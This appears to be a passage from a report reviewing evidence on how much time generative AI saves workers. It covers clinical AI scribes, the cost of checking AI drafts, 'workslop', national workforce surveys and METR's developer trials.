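
### Five health systems

Rotenstein and colleagues followed far more people, but did not randomise them. Their data cover 8,581 clinicians between June 2023 and August 2025, of whom 1,809 received a scribe. At four of the five systems, the clinicians who received one had chosen to. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in adopters' time with the change in other clinicians' time over the same months. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, but it cannot rule out that people took up a scribe just when something else in their work was changing.

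For every eight scheduled hours, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation than they would have if they had followed their colleagues' trend. Total time in the record fell by 13.4 minutes, and work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other record work, such as messages from patients, but the gap between 16 and 13.4 minutes is well within the margins of error.

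Time savings differed greatly between specialties. Primary care clinicians saved 27 minutes of documentation time, while surgical specialists saved 7. Adopters who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved more time than other adopters.

| Group given a scribe | Share of visits or notes using it | Time saved on notes |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, DAX | 34% | No significant saving |
| UCLA, Nabla | 30% | 7 min 40 s per 20 patients |
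| Wisconsin | 71% (median) | 21 min per eight-hour day |
| Five systems, all adopters | Varied | 16 min per eight scheduled hours |
| Five systems, frequent users | 50% or more | 27 min per eight scheduled hours |

Differences in use alone could explain much of the gap between UCLA and Wisconsin. If the Nabla saving grew in proportion to use, it would reach about 18 minutes per 20 patients at 71% use. That estimate may be unreliable, since the DAX physicians used their scribe slightly more often than the Nabla physicians and saved no measurable time. Some of the pattern may also arise because people use a tool more when they find that it saves them time. Only about a third of the adopters in the five systems were frequent users.

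### Sixteen minutes in a working day

The 16 minutes saved is a tenth of the time adopters had been spending on documentation, but only 3.3% of an eight-hour day. These clinicians also spent 3.5 hours in the record outside the schedule, so the saving is 2.3% of the 11.5-hour total. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, puts the saving in total record time at about two minutes per hour of care.

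Adopters also saw 0.49 more patients a week than the trend among their colleagues would predict, an increase of 1.7%. Average weekly visits fell in both groups over the study period, but fell less among adopters. These were academic clinicians with only about 28 visits a week. Assuming each visit takes half an hour, they have 14 scheduled hours a week, and the scribe saves them about 28 minutes of documentation. The extra half-visit would take up about 15 of those minutes, not counting any follow-up messages or test results. Better notes may also have allowed clinics to bill some visits at a higher rate.

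AI can also save the time of the human scribes who listen in and type for some doctors. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of the research, cites a human scribe programme at two emergency departments that cut documentation time by 36%, well above the 10% for AI in the five systems. But the scribes' own hours also have to be counted. After the Wisconsin trial, UW Health expanded its use of AI, and the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35. Afshar and Baumann put the saving at $4.4 million. A doctor who switches from a human scribe to an AI one may save no time, while the organisation saves most of another person's working day.

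### What happens during the visit

The time logged for a note can be wrong, because a note may stay open while the doctor does something else. Tan and colleagues instead had observers in the consulting room time nine clinicians over 169 consultations, in one clinic session with the hospital's own scribe and one without. Documentation time, which they defined as all the time the clinician spent interacting with the computer, fell 15% with the scribe, from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient. This time included waiting for the draft, correcting it and copying it into the record.

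The visit itself took about 11 minutes either way. Total time per patient, including preparation and any writing afterwards, went from 13.7 to 13.2 minutes, a difference that could easily be chance. The clinicians could not have seen noticeably more patients.

The averages suggest that clinicians with the scribe typed less while the patient was talking, but spent about as long on paperwork before and after the visit. Without the scribe, a visit lasted 11.5 minutes and the whole cycle 13.7, which left only 2.2 minutes outside the visit. At least 3.1 of the 5.3 minutes of computer work must therefore have taken place during the visit. With the scribe, there were 2.3 minutes outside the visit and at least 2.2 minutes of computer work during it. Clinicians looked at the patient for 77% of the visit, up from 70%.

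This was a small study of experienced users, who chose which sessions the observers attended. They also had to finish their notes on the spot, so the study doesn't measure note-writing in the evenings. Its 15% result is still much closer to the results from the logs than to those from staged visits. In the simulation reported in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took 36.3% of the encounter by hand and 11.2% with a scribe, a reduction of 69%. As with the early experiments on office writing, a staged task probably suits the tool better than an ordinary day's work, since real patients have years of records and test results that nobody reads aloud.

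### Why exhaustion fell by more than the minutes suggest

In the Wisconsin trial, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion was 56.1% without the scribe and 35.4% with it, a large difference for a tool that saved 21 minutes a day. A before-and-after study at six health systems, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the study of five systems, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time savings were unlikely to fully explain such changes.

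The DAX group at UCLA provides the best evidence that exhaustion depends on more than time spent. Those physicians saved no measurable time, yet their work exhaustion score improved by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with the control group. The Nabla group, which did save time, improved by 0.23. The task load score, which runs from 0 to 400, fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla.

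A likelier explanation is that the scribe makes the work less mentally demanding. A doctor who types during a visit has to listen, decide what matters and compose sentences at the same time. One who puts the notes off has to remember each patient until the evening. Correcting a draft also takes time, but the draft already records most of what the doctor would have to remember. Clinicians' own accounts fit this explanation. In the six-system study, the mental load of writing notes improved by 2.64 points on a ten-point scale and the ability to give patients undivided attention by 2.05, according to HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout*. Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed ten of the Wisconsin participants, who described less stress and more focus on the patient. All ten used the software in most of their visits, so they were probably among the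 more satisfied users.

Doctors know whether they have a scribe, and those who wanted one may report feeling better simply because they got it. This could explain some of the improvement. Low response rates are also a problem in some surveys. At Mass General Brigham, 22% of pilot users answered the questionnaire after 84 days, and at Emory Healthcare 11% answered after 60, as the Harvard Gazette reported in *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025). People who had stopped using the tool had little reason to reply. Low response rates cannot explain the Wisconsin result, because participants there completed 99.7% of the surveys. But *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pools the available studies and calculates that a new clinic introducing a scribe could plausibly see no fall in burnout. The relief is probably real in many places,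 but its size is uncertain.

Counting only hours therefore leaves out part of the burden of documentation. A minute of typing in a quiet office and a minute of typing while a patient describes chest pain look the same in a log, but the second also takes attention away from the patient. Exhaustion also has later costs, when clinicians cut their hours or resign. *Beyond Time Saved* cites an estimate that these come to $4.6 billion a year in the United States. The UCLA trial lasted two months and the Wisconsin trial six, too short to tell whether scribes keep clinicians in their jobs.

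DAX saved no meaningful time at UCLA, though the physicians who used it would still value the relief from exhaustion. That relief does not let a hospital schedule extra patients, so the hospital should count it separately from time saved.

### How good the notes are

A note that is quicker to write but leaves things out makes more work for whoever reads it next. Several research teams have tested for this by having reviewers score notes without knowing whether AI had drafted them.

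The least favourable result comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US military. Its researchers gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 reviewers scored the notes. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, as UW Medicine reported in *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). Two of the recordings included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. Real clinics have accents and noise too, but a large gap on a difficult recording may be a poor guide to routine visits.

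*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI drafts with notes that specialists wrote from the same recordings of 97 real visits. Overall quality was almost the same, averaging 4.20 out of 5 for the AI drafts and 4.25 for the specialists' notes. The AI drafts were more thorough (4.22 against 3.80) but much less succinct (3.72 against 4.40). Reviewers found invented content in 31% of the AI drafts and 20% of the specialists' notes, but still preferred the AI draft more often, by 47% to 39%. The study came from Suki, the company that makes the AI scribe, and excluded recordings with very poor sound.

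Both comparisons tested drafts that no clinician had corrected, but in practice clinicians review notes before they enter the record. *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice* (Olsen, Harbig and colleagues, 2026) evaluated these reviewed notes. Two outside physicians scored 475 notes by 20 family doctors, about half of them from before the doctors had a scribe. Average quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 5. But one reviewer scored the later notes much higher than the earlier ones (4.63 against 4.00), while the other scored them slightly lower (4.44 against 4.58), so the safest reading is that the edited notes were about as good as the old ones.

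That makes the clinician's review hard to cut. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. Omissions are harder to spot than wrong pronouns because the doctor has to remember what the patient said, which is more difficult if the drafts are left until the evening.

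## Checking, repairing and reading what AI writes

Clinicians check a draft note against a visit they have just attended. Office workers often know less about what they are checking, because a model can fill a report with claims about a market, a contract or another team's project that they have never looked into. They can spend time confirming those claims, or send the report and leave the checking to its readers.

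### When checking takes less time than writing

Writing a factual document involves establishing the facts and putting them into words. AI takes over most of the wording, but the author still has to confirm the facts. In an invented example, a report needs 20 minutes of looking things up and 40 minutes of composing. With AI, the author spends 15 minutes on the prompt, 5 reading the draft and the same 20 on the facts, which saves 20 minutes. If looking things up took 45 of the original 60 minutes, the AI version would take 65 minutes, and writing without AI would be quicker. For the same reason, AI saves more time on a polite refusal, whose author already knows the facts, than on a market overview.

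Some drafts never become usable. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, report that workers regard 36% of their AI sessions as failures that need a full restart or substantial rework. Let W be the time a document takes by hand and f the chance that the author ends up writing it by hand after all. Trying AI first then takes w + v + f·W on average, where w is prompting and v is checking, so it saves time only if

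w + v < (1 − f)·W

If f is 0.36, prompting and checking together must take less than 64% of the time the task takes by hand to save any time. That allows about 38 minutes for a report that takes an hour to write by hand, and just under two minutes for an email that takes three. This is a pessimistic reading of the 36%, since a second prompt will often fix a failed session.

How long to keep checking depends on what a mistake would cost. At $40 an hour, a minute of checking costs about 67 cents. Another minute is worth spending if it has at least a 1 in 75 chance of catching a $50 error, while for a $10,000 error a 1 in 15,000 chance is enough. So a model that makes fewer mistakes shortens the checking of a routine update much more than the checking of a contract.

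In practice nobody knows these chances. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, points out that writers can usually tell when a text is finished, but checkers don't know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what form it might take. She calls the resulting effort the "verification burden" (Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*). In the Singapore hospital study, documentation took 15% less time with the scribe, even counting the time clinicians spent correcting drafts, so Wilkins goes too far in concluding that AI is more trouble than it's worth.

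Fluent text is also harder to check. Hinds and colleagues argue that readers used to slow down when they saw typos and clumsy sentences, and that AI removes these signs but leaves other errors in place. They found more unchecked work among users of the tools with the largest reported productivity gains, and suspect that people watch a capable system less closely. The comparison can't show that the better tools led people to check less, because heavy users also admit to more unchecked work and may prefer those tools.

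Checking can involve more than accuracy. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes workers who compared the output of several AI tools and then checked the text before a client saw it. They repaired drafts that didn't suit local circumstances, and some gave up when the repair took too much effort. Giving up makes sense once the repair would take longer than writing from scratch, but the time already spent on the draft is lost.

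### Eleven hours saved, six hours of upkeep

The best-known estimate of how much time this work takes the person using AI also comes from Hinds and colleagues, including Paul Leonardi, a professor of technology management at UC Santa Barbara. Their survey, published in June 2026, covered 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. Respondents said that AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week, and that they spent 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", the researchers' term for the work of making AI usable.

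| Time spent with AI | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 |
| Checking its output | 2.2 |
| Fixing problems and prompting again | 1.7 |
| Clean-up, switching between tools | 0.2 |
| Using AI to produce work | about 6.2 |
| Learning the tools and building agents | about 4.7 |

The last two rows are calculations from the percentages in the report, which put botsitting at 37% of all time spent with AI.

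The net saving depends heavily on whether the 11 hours were counted before or after subtracting the 6.4 hours of hidden labour. Glean, the company behind the survey, treats the 11 hours as the total before subtraction. Its press release, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), describes much of the saved time as lost to this labour, and its *AI has arrived at work. The organizational impact hasn't* places the 6.4 hours "alongside" the 11. Leonardi told the Miami Herald, in *AI is cutting hours of office work*, that most people don't realise how long they spend on the tools to get the savings they report. On Glean's reading, the net saving is 4.6 hours a week. Subtracting the time spent on learning and building agents as well would leave nothing, although some of that time should save more later.

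The respondents may have already subtracted the time they spend checking. Someone who used to finish at six and now finishes at five will probably report an hour saved, and that hour already allows for checking. But the 11 hours may not come from such comparisons. Respondents also estimated that AI automates 27% of their output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. If the figure came from that calculation, which is a guess, it measures how long the automated work would once have taken, and the time spent on upkeep still has to be subtracted.

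So the survey is consistent with anything from 4.6 to 11 hours a week, all based on respondents' memory. Even the lower figure is more than twice the 2 hours a week that Copilot users saved on email in the Microsoft trial. Newer tools and a wider range of tasks could explain part of the gap. The sample also leaned towards technology companies and people who use AI a lot.

Glean paid for the research through its Work AI Institute, which Rebecca Hinds runs. The company sells software that connects AI to a firm's own documents, so that workers don't have to supply the context themselves. It therefore benefits if readers believe that AI saves a great deal of time and that missing context wastes much of it. In the survey, access to context had a modest effect on botsitting. Workers whose AI tools could reach the information they needed spent 9% less of their AI time on it, a saving of roughly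 half an hour a week for a typical user.

Glean acknowledges that not all of the 6.4 hours is waste. Prompting and checking replace time the writer would have spent composing. People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for the least successful users. A writer who spent less time checking would look more efficient, but might only pass the work on to someone else. In the same survey, 41% said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain if asked, and 12% had knowingly used output they believed was wrong.

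### Workslop and the $9 million estimate

Colleagues then have to deal with whatever the author missed. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) called this problem "workslop" in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*. The researchers, from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab, surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers. Nolan (2025) reported in *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?* that 40% had received workslop in the past month and spent nearly two hours on each case. The researchers used these times and the respondents' salaries to calculate a cost of $186 a month per worker, and more than $9 million a year for a firm of 10,000.

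The $186 applies only to workers who receive workslop, as BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* makes clear. The annual figure is therefore

10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12 = $8.9 million

The estimated annual cost of workslop to a firm of 10,000 passes $9 million, reaching $9.15 million, only with the unrounded share, which The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* gives as 41%. The multiplication is correct, but a firm of that size that pays $40 an hour spends over $800 million a year on wages, so even if the estimate is accurate, workslop would cost it about 1% of payroll.

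The larger problem is that most of the two hours may not be extra time. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives a slightly different average of 1 hour 51 minutes, and reports that this was about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. The recipient might have spent the other hour and a half on a properly written version anyway, or the sender might have needed that long to do the job that the recipient ended up doing. Either way, the recipient's time overstates the organisation's loss. If only the 20 minutes count, the $186 falls to about $34, and the $9 million to $1.6 million.

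Even that figure could be too high or too low, depending on the sender's time. Suppose the recipient lost 20 minutes. If the sender saved an hour by using AI, the firm still saved 40 minutes overall. If the sender spent half an hour prompting and the recipient then redid everything, the firm lost 50 minutes.

The survey's questions about workslop also cover only failures. A worker who received ten useful AI drafts and one bad one would report the two hours spent on the bad one, but not the time saved on the other ten. Respondents also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI. They probably remember an annoying document that sounds like a chatbot more easily than a good one, and are more likely to attribute it to AI.

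The researchers also made no comparison with the years before ChatGPT. Employees were already producing poor memos, slides and emails, as Axios pointed out in *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). If AI replaced a bad memo with an equally bad one, readers were no worse off. To measure the change, the researchers would have needed to ask how often people received useless work of any kind before and after AI tools arrived.

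BetterUp has a commercial interest in high figures for workslop, and its *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* presents them beside a pitch for its coaching platform. That doesn't mean the problem is imaginary, and 53% of respondents made the unflattering admission that at least some of the work they send may be workslop.

Later figures suggest a smaller loss of time. A follow-up by the same team, *Workslop* (2026), found that 38% of desk workers had received such work and spent an estimated 3.4 hours a month on it, according to *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026). Averaged over all desk workers, including those who received none, that is about 18 minutes a week. Hinds and colleagues estimate 12 minutes a week for clean-up and switching between tools, and their respondents needed only 19 to 23 minutes to clean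 up each incident. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates, but both suggest that the average worker loses much less time to colleagues' bad AI output than to checking their own.

Some people may have much more bad work to deal with than the average suggests. In the BetterUp survey, 54% of managers had received workslop, compared with 38.5% of other staff, and an hour of a manager's time usually costs more. About half of recipients also considered the sender less reliable afterwards, and a Microsoft employee told Choudhuri and colleagues that after one such document they would be "on guard" for anything else from that person. That caution makes the next document take longer to read, even if it is good.

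### One check or five

Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft staff what they expect of co-workers who share work made with AI. Of about 990 people who answered, 63.6% said the sender should read and verify it first. A common complaint, from 18.9%, was that AI had moved work to the recipient, who had to check claims, read unnecessarily long text or redo the job. Because people answered in their own words, the 18.9% counts only those who mentioned the problem, and the share who have experienced it could be much higher. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, has made the same complaint about unreviewed AI output, as Southern reported in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (2026).

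Some senders attach a warning that the text is AI-generated and needs checking. One respondent described this as "subcontracting the work to ME". The objection is partly about manners, but the practice can also waste time. If an author skips a ten-minute check and five readers each do it instead, the team uses 50 minutes to save 10. The readers will probably need longer than ten minutes each, since they don't know what the author asked for or which sources the model had. The text will also go unchecked if every reader assumes that someone else has checked it.

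A warning is more useful when it is specific. Respondents accepted rough AI drafts that came with a note on what the sender had checked and what was still open, because a reader can then go straight to the doubtful parts. Sometimes the reader is the better checker. A lawyer can spot a wrong clause in seconds that a salesperson would take an hour to find, so the fastest arrangement is for the salesperson to check the prices and say plainly that nobody has checked the legal terms.

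Inside one company, a manager who sees both the sender's and the recipient's work can insist on such a rule, but nobody has that authority when the text goes to another organisation.

### Summaries as relief for the reader

The same tools can save readers time by summarizing long documents. Suppose a report takes 8 minutes to read and its summary takes 1, and that 30% of readers still need the full text. The average reader then spends 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4 minutes, and five readers save 23 minutes in total. With these numbers, a summary saves time as long as fewer than seven in eight readers need the full text.

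Omissions can use up much of that saving. If the summary leaves out something important for one reader in 20, and fixing the omission takes an hour, the expected loss is 3 of the 4.6 minutes saved per reader. A summary is therefore safer for people who only want to know whether a document concerns them than for people who must act on the details.

In the Copilot trial, licence-holders spent less time reading email, as one would expect if summaries helped. But the licence also included drafting and search tools, so the trial can't isolate the effect of summaries, and it didn't test what readers understood. To settle the question, an experiment would have to give some readers the full text and others a summary, time them all, and check whether they made the right decisions.

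A reader who doesn't trust an AI summary may ask the document's author to check it. One Microsoft employee told Choudhuri and colleagues that a co-worker had used AI to summarise a document the employee had written, then asked the employee whether the summary was correct. The employee had to read the summary so that the co-worker could avoid reading the document. It would have been better for the employee to put a checked summary at the top of the document, because one person who knows the material can then do the checking for all the readers.

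*The Fabricated Front* (2026), which analyses workers' accounts of using AI, also describes a feedback loop with automatic meeting notes. The notes make it easier to skip a meeting, and when fewer people attend, fewer can notice that the notes are wrong. A project lead at a software company also warned that the AI can fail to assign tasks to people. Skipping a meeting saves far more time than reading a summary instead of an email, so it may still be worthwhile for a routine update, as long as a few of those present read the notes.

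### From notes to memo and back

These uses of AI can cancel each other out. One person gives a model six bullet points and gets a two-page memo, and the recipient has another model reduce it to six bullet points. A Microsoft employee feared that AI would soon write messages that other AI would answer, which would show that "I'm not important enough" for a person to write to.

The loop can take far less time than writing and reading a report without AI. Suppose the notes take 5 minutes to write, the author spends 10 minutes checking the memo, and five readers each spend a minute on a summary. The total is 20 minutes, compared with 90 for the report in the earlier example. Sending the notes instead would take 15 minutes if each reader needed 2 minutes to understand them. If the author skips the check, the loop takes only 10 minutes, but the organisation then has a memo on file that no human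 has read and nobody can vouch for.

The main loss is accuracy. The first model may add claims that the author never made, and the second may drop the point that mattered or keep one of the additions. Unless the first model can search other files, anything in the memo that wasn't in the notes is either general knowledge or made up. The recipient can't tell which of the six points they receive were among the author's original six.

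Expanding notes is worthwhile when they lack something readers need. A new client won't understand the abbreviations, a regulator may want full sentences, and someone writing in a second language may get a clearer text than they could produce alone. Readers can also ask for versions that suit them, so one long memo may serve an engineer and an accountant better than either's bullet points would. But a colleague who already knows the project gets nothing from the longer version.

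People may still send the long version because a bare list looks careless. A long, well-written memo used to be some evidence that its author had thought about the subject, but AI has made that evidence nearly worthless. Readers now look for other signs. In the Microsoft survey, 15.0% complained of unreviewed AI text or of stock phrases that gave it away. *The Fabricated Front* describes some workers who respond by searching AI text for telltale phrases and adding deliberate mistakes so that it looks as if a person wrote it. This is new busywork, because it takes effort and makes the document slightly worse.

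Another worker quoted there, who suspected that a colleague pasted every message into an AI tool, had adapted more usefully by starting to write messages as if they were prompts, clear and specific. The worker thought the two of them ought to "just skip the middleman".

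## Hours saved across whole workforces, and what firms report

The trials of email, clinical notes and short writing tasks each cover one kind of work. Nobody has run a trial on a whole country's workforce, so estimates for all workers come from surveys, and the results depend a good deal on what the surveys ask.

### What the surveys ask

Most researchers ask AI users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports the answers from March 2026. About 55% of American workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. The most common was searching for information or technical help (37%), while 32% used it to write communications, documentation or instructions and 27% used it for administrative tasks.

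Only 70% of these people had used AI at work in the previous week. Of that group, 25% said it had saved them less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours and 15% more than four. Another 10% said it had saved them no time, and 3% said they had needed extra time.

Averaging these answers requires guessing how much time people in each bracket saved. If the guesses are 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 6 hours, the average user saved about two hours that week. Those users were about 39% of all workers (70% of 55%), so the average across all workers was about 47 minutes, or 1.9% of a 40-hour week.

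The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming have asked almost the same question every quarter since late 2024, in an online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* counts workers who did not use generative AI as having saved nothing. It puts the saving at 1.41% of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026, or 34 and 52 minutes of a 40-hour week. The close match with the Census figure suggests that neither sample is badly skewed, but it can't show that people answer the question correctly.

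A third survey, from Northeastern University, points to a larger total. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026, including 20,275 workers. Of the workers, 33% used AI at least monthly and said it saved them at least an hour a week. Half of the hours saved went to 8% of workers.

Lazer and colleagues also found that 9% of workers claimed to save eight hours or more. If the top 8% each saved at least eight hours, they alone add at least 0.64 hours to the average across all workers. Since they account for half of all the time saved, the average must be at least 1.28 hours.

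| Survey in 2026 | What the researchers asked | Average saving, all workers |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau, March | Extra hours needed last week without AI | About 47 minutes a week (estimated from brackets) |
| Bick and colleagues, second quarter | Extra hours needed last week without AI | 52 minutes per 40 hours |
| Lazer and colleagues, June to August | Hours a week that AI saves | At least 77 minutes a week (implied) |

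Much of the difference may come from how the surveys record large savings. The highest answer in the quarterly survey is "more than 4" hours, so a worker who saves 5 hours gives the same answer as one who saves 20. The Northeastern researchers could distinguish moderate savings from very large ones, so their total depends on a small group of people who reported very large savings. Their sample also came from an online panel of people who had volunteered for surveys, who may use AI more than most people do.

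### Large savings on few hours

A saving of 2% looks tiny beside the 40% that Noy and Zhang measured in their writing experiment, but the two are compatible. For late 2024, Bick and colleagues estimated that workers used generative AI in between 1% and 5% of all working hours, and saved 1.4%. Call the assisted share a and the saving s. Without AI, the assisted work would have taken a + s, so AI shortened it by

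s / (a + s)

If a is 5%, the fraction is 1.4/6.4, or 22%. If a is 1%, it is 1.4/2.4, or 58%. The experimental result falls within this range. The workforce total was low mainly because people did nearly all their work without AI.

Use has grown since then, but unevenly. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed each worker ten tasks typical of their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they regularly used AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but no more than 70% of the people doing any given task used AI for it. Two people with the same job often differ in their use of AI, and the task someone is doing explains only about 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it.

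Clerical workers use AI much less than researchers expected. Earlier studies had scored occupations by how much of their work a language model could speed up. From those scores, Bick and colleagues calculated that 61% of medical secretaries would be using AI, but only 17% were. They predicted 54% for receptionists and found 8%, and predicted 56% for data entry keyers and found 27%. Only 15% of the workers who prepare medical documents used AI for that task, and only 8% of those who check documents for accuracy or compliance used it for checking. By comparison, 80% of chief executives used AI.

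The researchers suggest that confidentiality rules, fixed procedures, limited technical skills and weak incentives hold back clerical workers' use of AI, but their data do not show which matters most. Obtaining formal documentation or authorisation, a form of busywork, is an exception. Of the workers who do this, 46% used AI for it, about five times the predicted share.

Bick and colleagues report that workers in business and financial jobs saved 3.2% of their hours in the first quarter of 2026, twice the share of a year earlier. Their figure for administrative and support services, an industry that also includes waste collection, rose from 1.3% to 3.5% in a single quarter, after more than a year at around 1%. A real change that sudden is unlikely. A survey of 5,000 people includes few from any one industry, so a few people reporting large savings can move the figure.

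The saving for all workers may keep growing as people learn. Among current users, those who had used AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks on average than newcomers in the same occupation, and the average worker had 4.7 tasks. But people who start early may just be keener on AI. The overall saving has risen by about half in six quarters but hardly moved in the latest one, from 2.16% to 2.17%. It also paused in mid-2025 and then rose again.

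### Time and editing, task by task

In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans whether each of ten common tasks now took more or less time than before, rather than asking for a weekly total. According to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), workers reported saving time in 37% of cases when AI did part of a task and in 53% when it did most or all of it. About one in six tasks took longer than before, and that share hardly depended on how much of the task AI did.

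Some of those slower tasks may take longer because people now do them more thoroughly or more often, and those people may still get more done per hour. Comparing time spent now with time spent before can't separate this extra work from time lost to prompting the AI and fixing its output.

Record-keeping, an obvious place to look for busywork, had the lowest use of AI. Among workers who maintain records, 25% used AI to do it, compared with 57% of those who design software. Yet 5.3% of all respondents said AI had taken over record-keeping that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor, the third-highest share among the ten tasks. Across all ten, 20% reported at least one such change.

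Surveys of workers' own hours may understate how much time AI saves on work that people used to delegate. A manager who used to leave the minutes to an assistant and now produces them with AI spends more time on minutes than before, though the organisation as a whole may spend much less.

Respondents said they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworked or redid 5%. In the survey by Hinds and colleagues, respondents regarded 36% of their AI sessions as failures. These results may both be accurate, because a worker may abandon two sessions before getting a draft worth keeping, and then barely edit it. Outputs that need little editing can still take time to check. An author can spend 20 minutes confirming figures and change nothing. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they saved time.

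### Counting work that nobody would have done

Asking how long "the same work" would have taken without AI can show hours saved even when employees have no more time for anything else. Suppose an employee used to write two reports a week, at an hour each. With AI a report takes half an hour, and the employee now writes four. Those four reports would have taken four hours without AI, so the correct answer to the survey question is that AI saved two hours. But the employee still spends two hours a week on reports.

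The organisation benefits if the two extra reports are useful, but if nobody needs them, the reported saving consists entirely of new busywork. The answers to this question therefore measure the work people did with AI by the hours it would have taken without AI. They equal the time AI freed only if people would have done all the same work without it.

Between February and April 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 349 technical workers, such as software engineers and academics, how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable it made what they produced. METR (2026) reported a median answer of three times for speed, but medians between 1.4 and 2 times for its three questions about value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but contributes little to the project. These workers aren't typical,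 and only about 2% of those METR contacted by email replied, but the gap between speed and value probably exists in office work too.

METR's staff also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They found public examples of the work for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. This is a reason to be careful with the Northeastern total, because half of it comes from the 8% of workers with the largest claims.

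### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge the time saved on work they would have done anyway. The best-known demonstration is a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers picked 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

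A possible explanation is that correcting a draft takes less effort than producing one, so the time seems to pass more quickly. That would fit the UCLA trial of AI scribes, in which doctors using DAX felt less exhausted without saving measurable time. The developers' slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because they mostly used the coding tool Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5, as Platformer pointed out, and much stronger models have appeared since.

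METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that write and test code by themselves. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why the trial did not give a clear answer. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results suggest a speed-up, but either could be due to chance.

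The researchers think the true speed-up was larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while waiting, which made it hard for them to tell how long each task took.

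An office trial would now face much the same difficulty, because the employees with the most to gain from AI are the least likely to give it up for six months to form a control group. One way round this is to compare two AI models instead. METR's small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Improvements in the models still save programmers time, but the pilot does not show how well people now judge their own savings.

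Subtracting 40 percentage points from every office survey would be a mistake, because the developers knew their own code extremely well, which left less for an early-2025 model to add, and because drafting an email is not much like repairing software. The Copilot trial is a closer comparison, and its usage records suggest that the average user probably saved between half an hour and two hours a week on email alone. The Census answers imply about two hours a week across all tasks, with better tools. These figures give no sign that the average office worker exaggerates wildly, but usage records don't similarly support claims of eight or eleven hours.

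### What executives report

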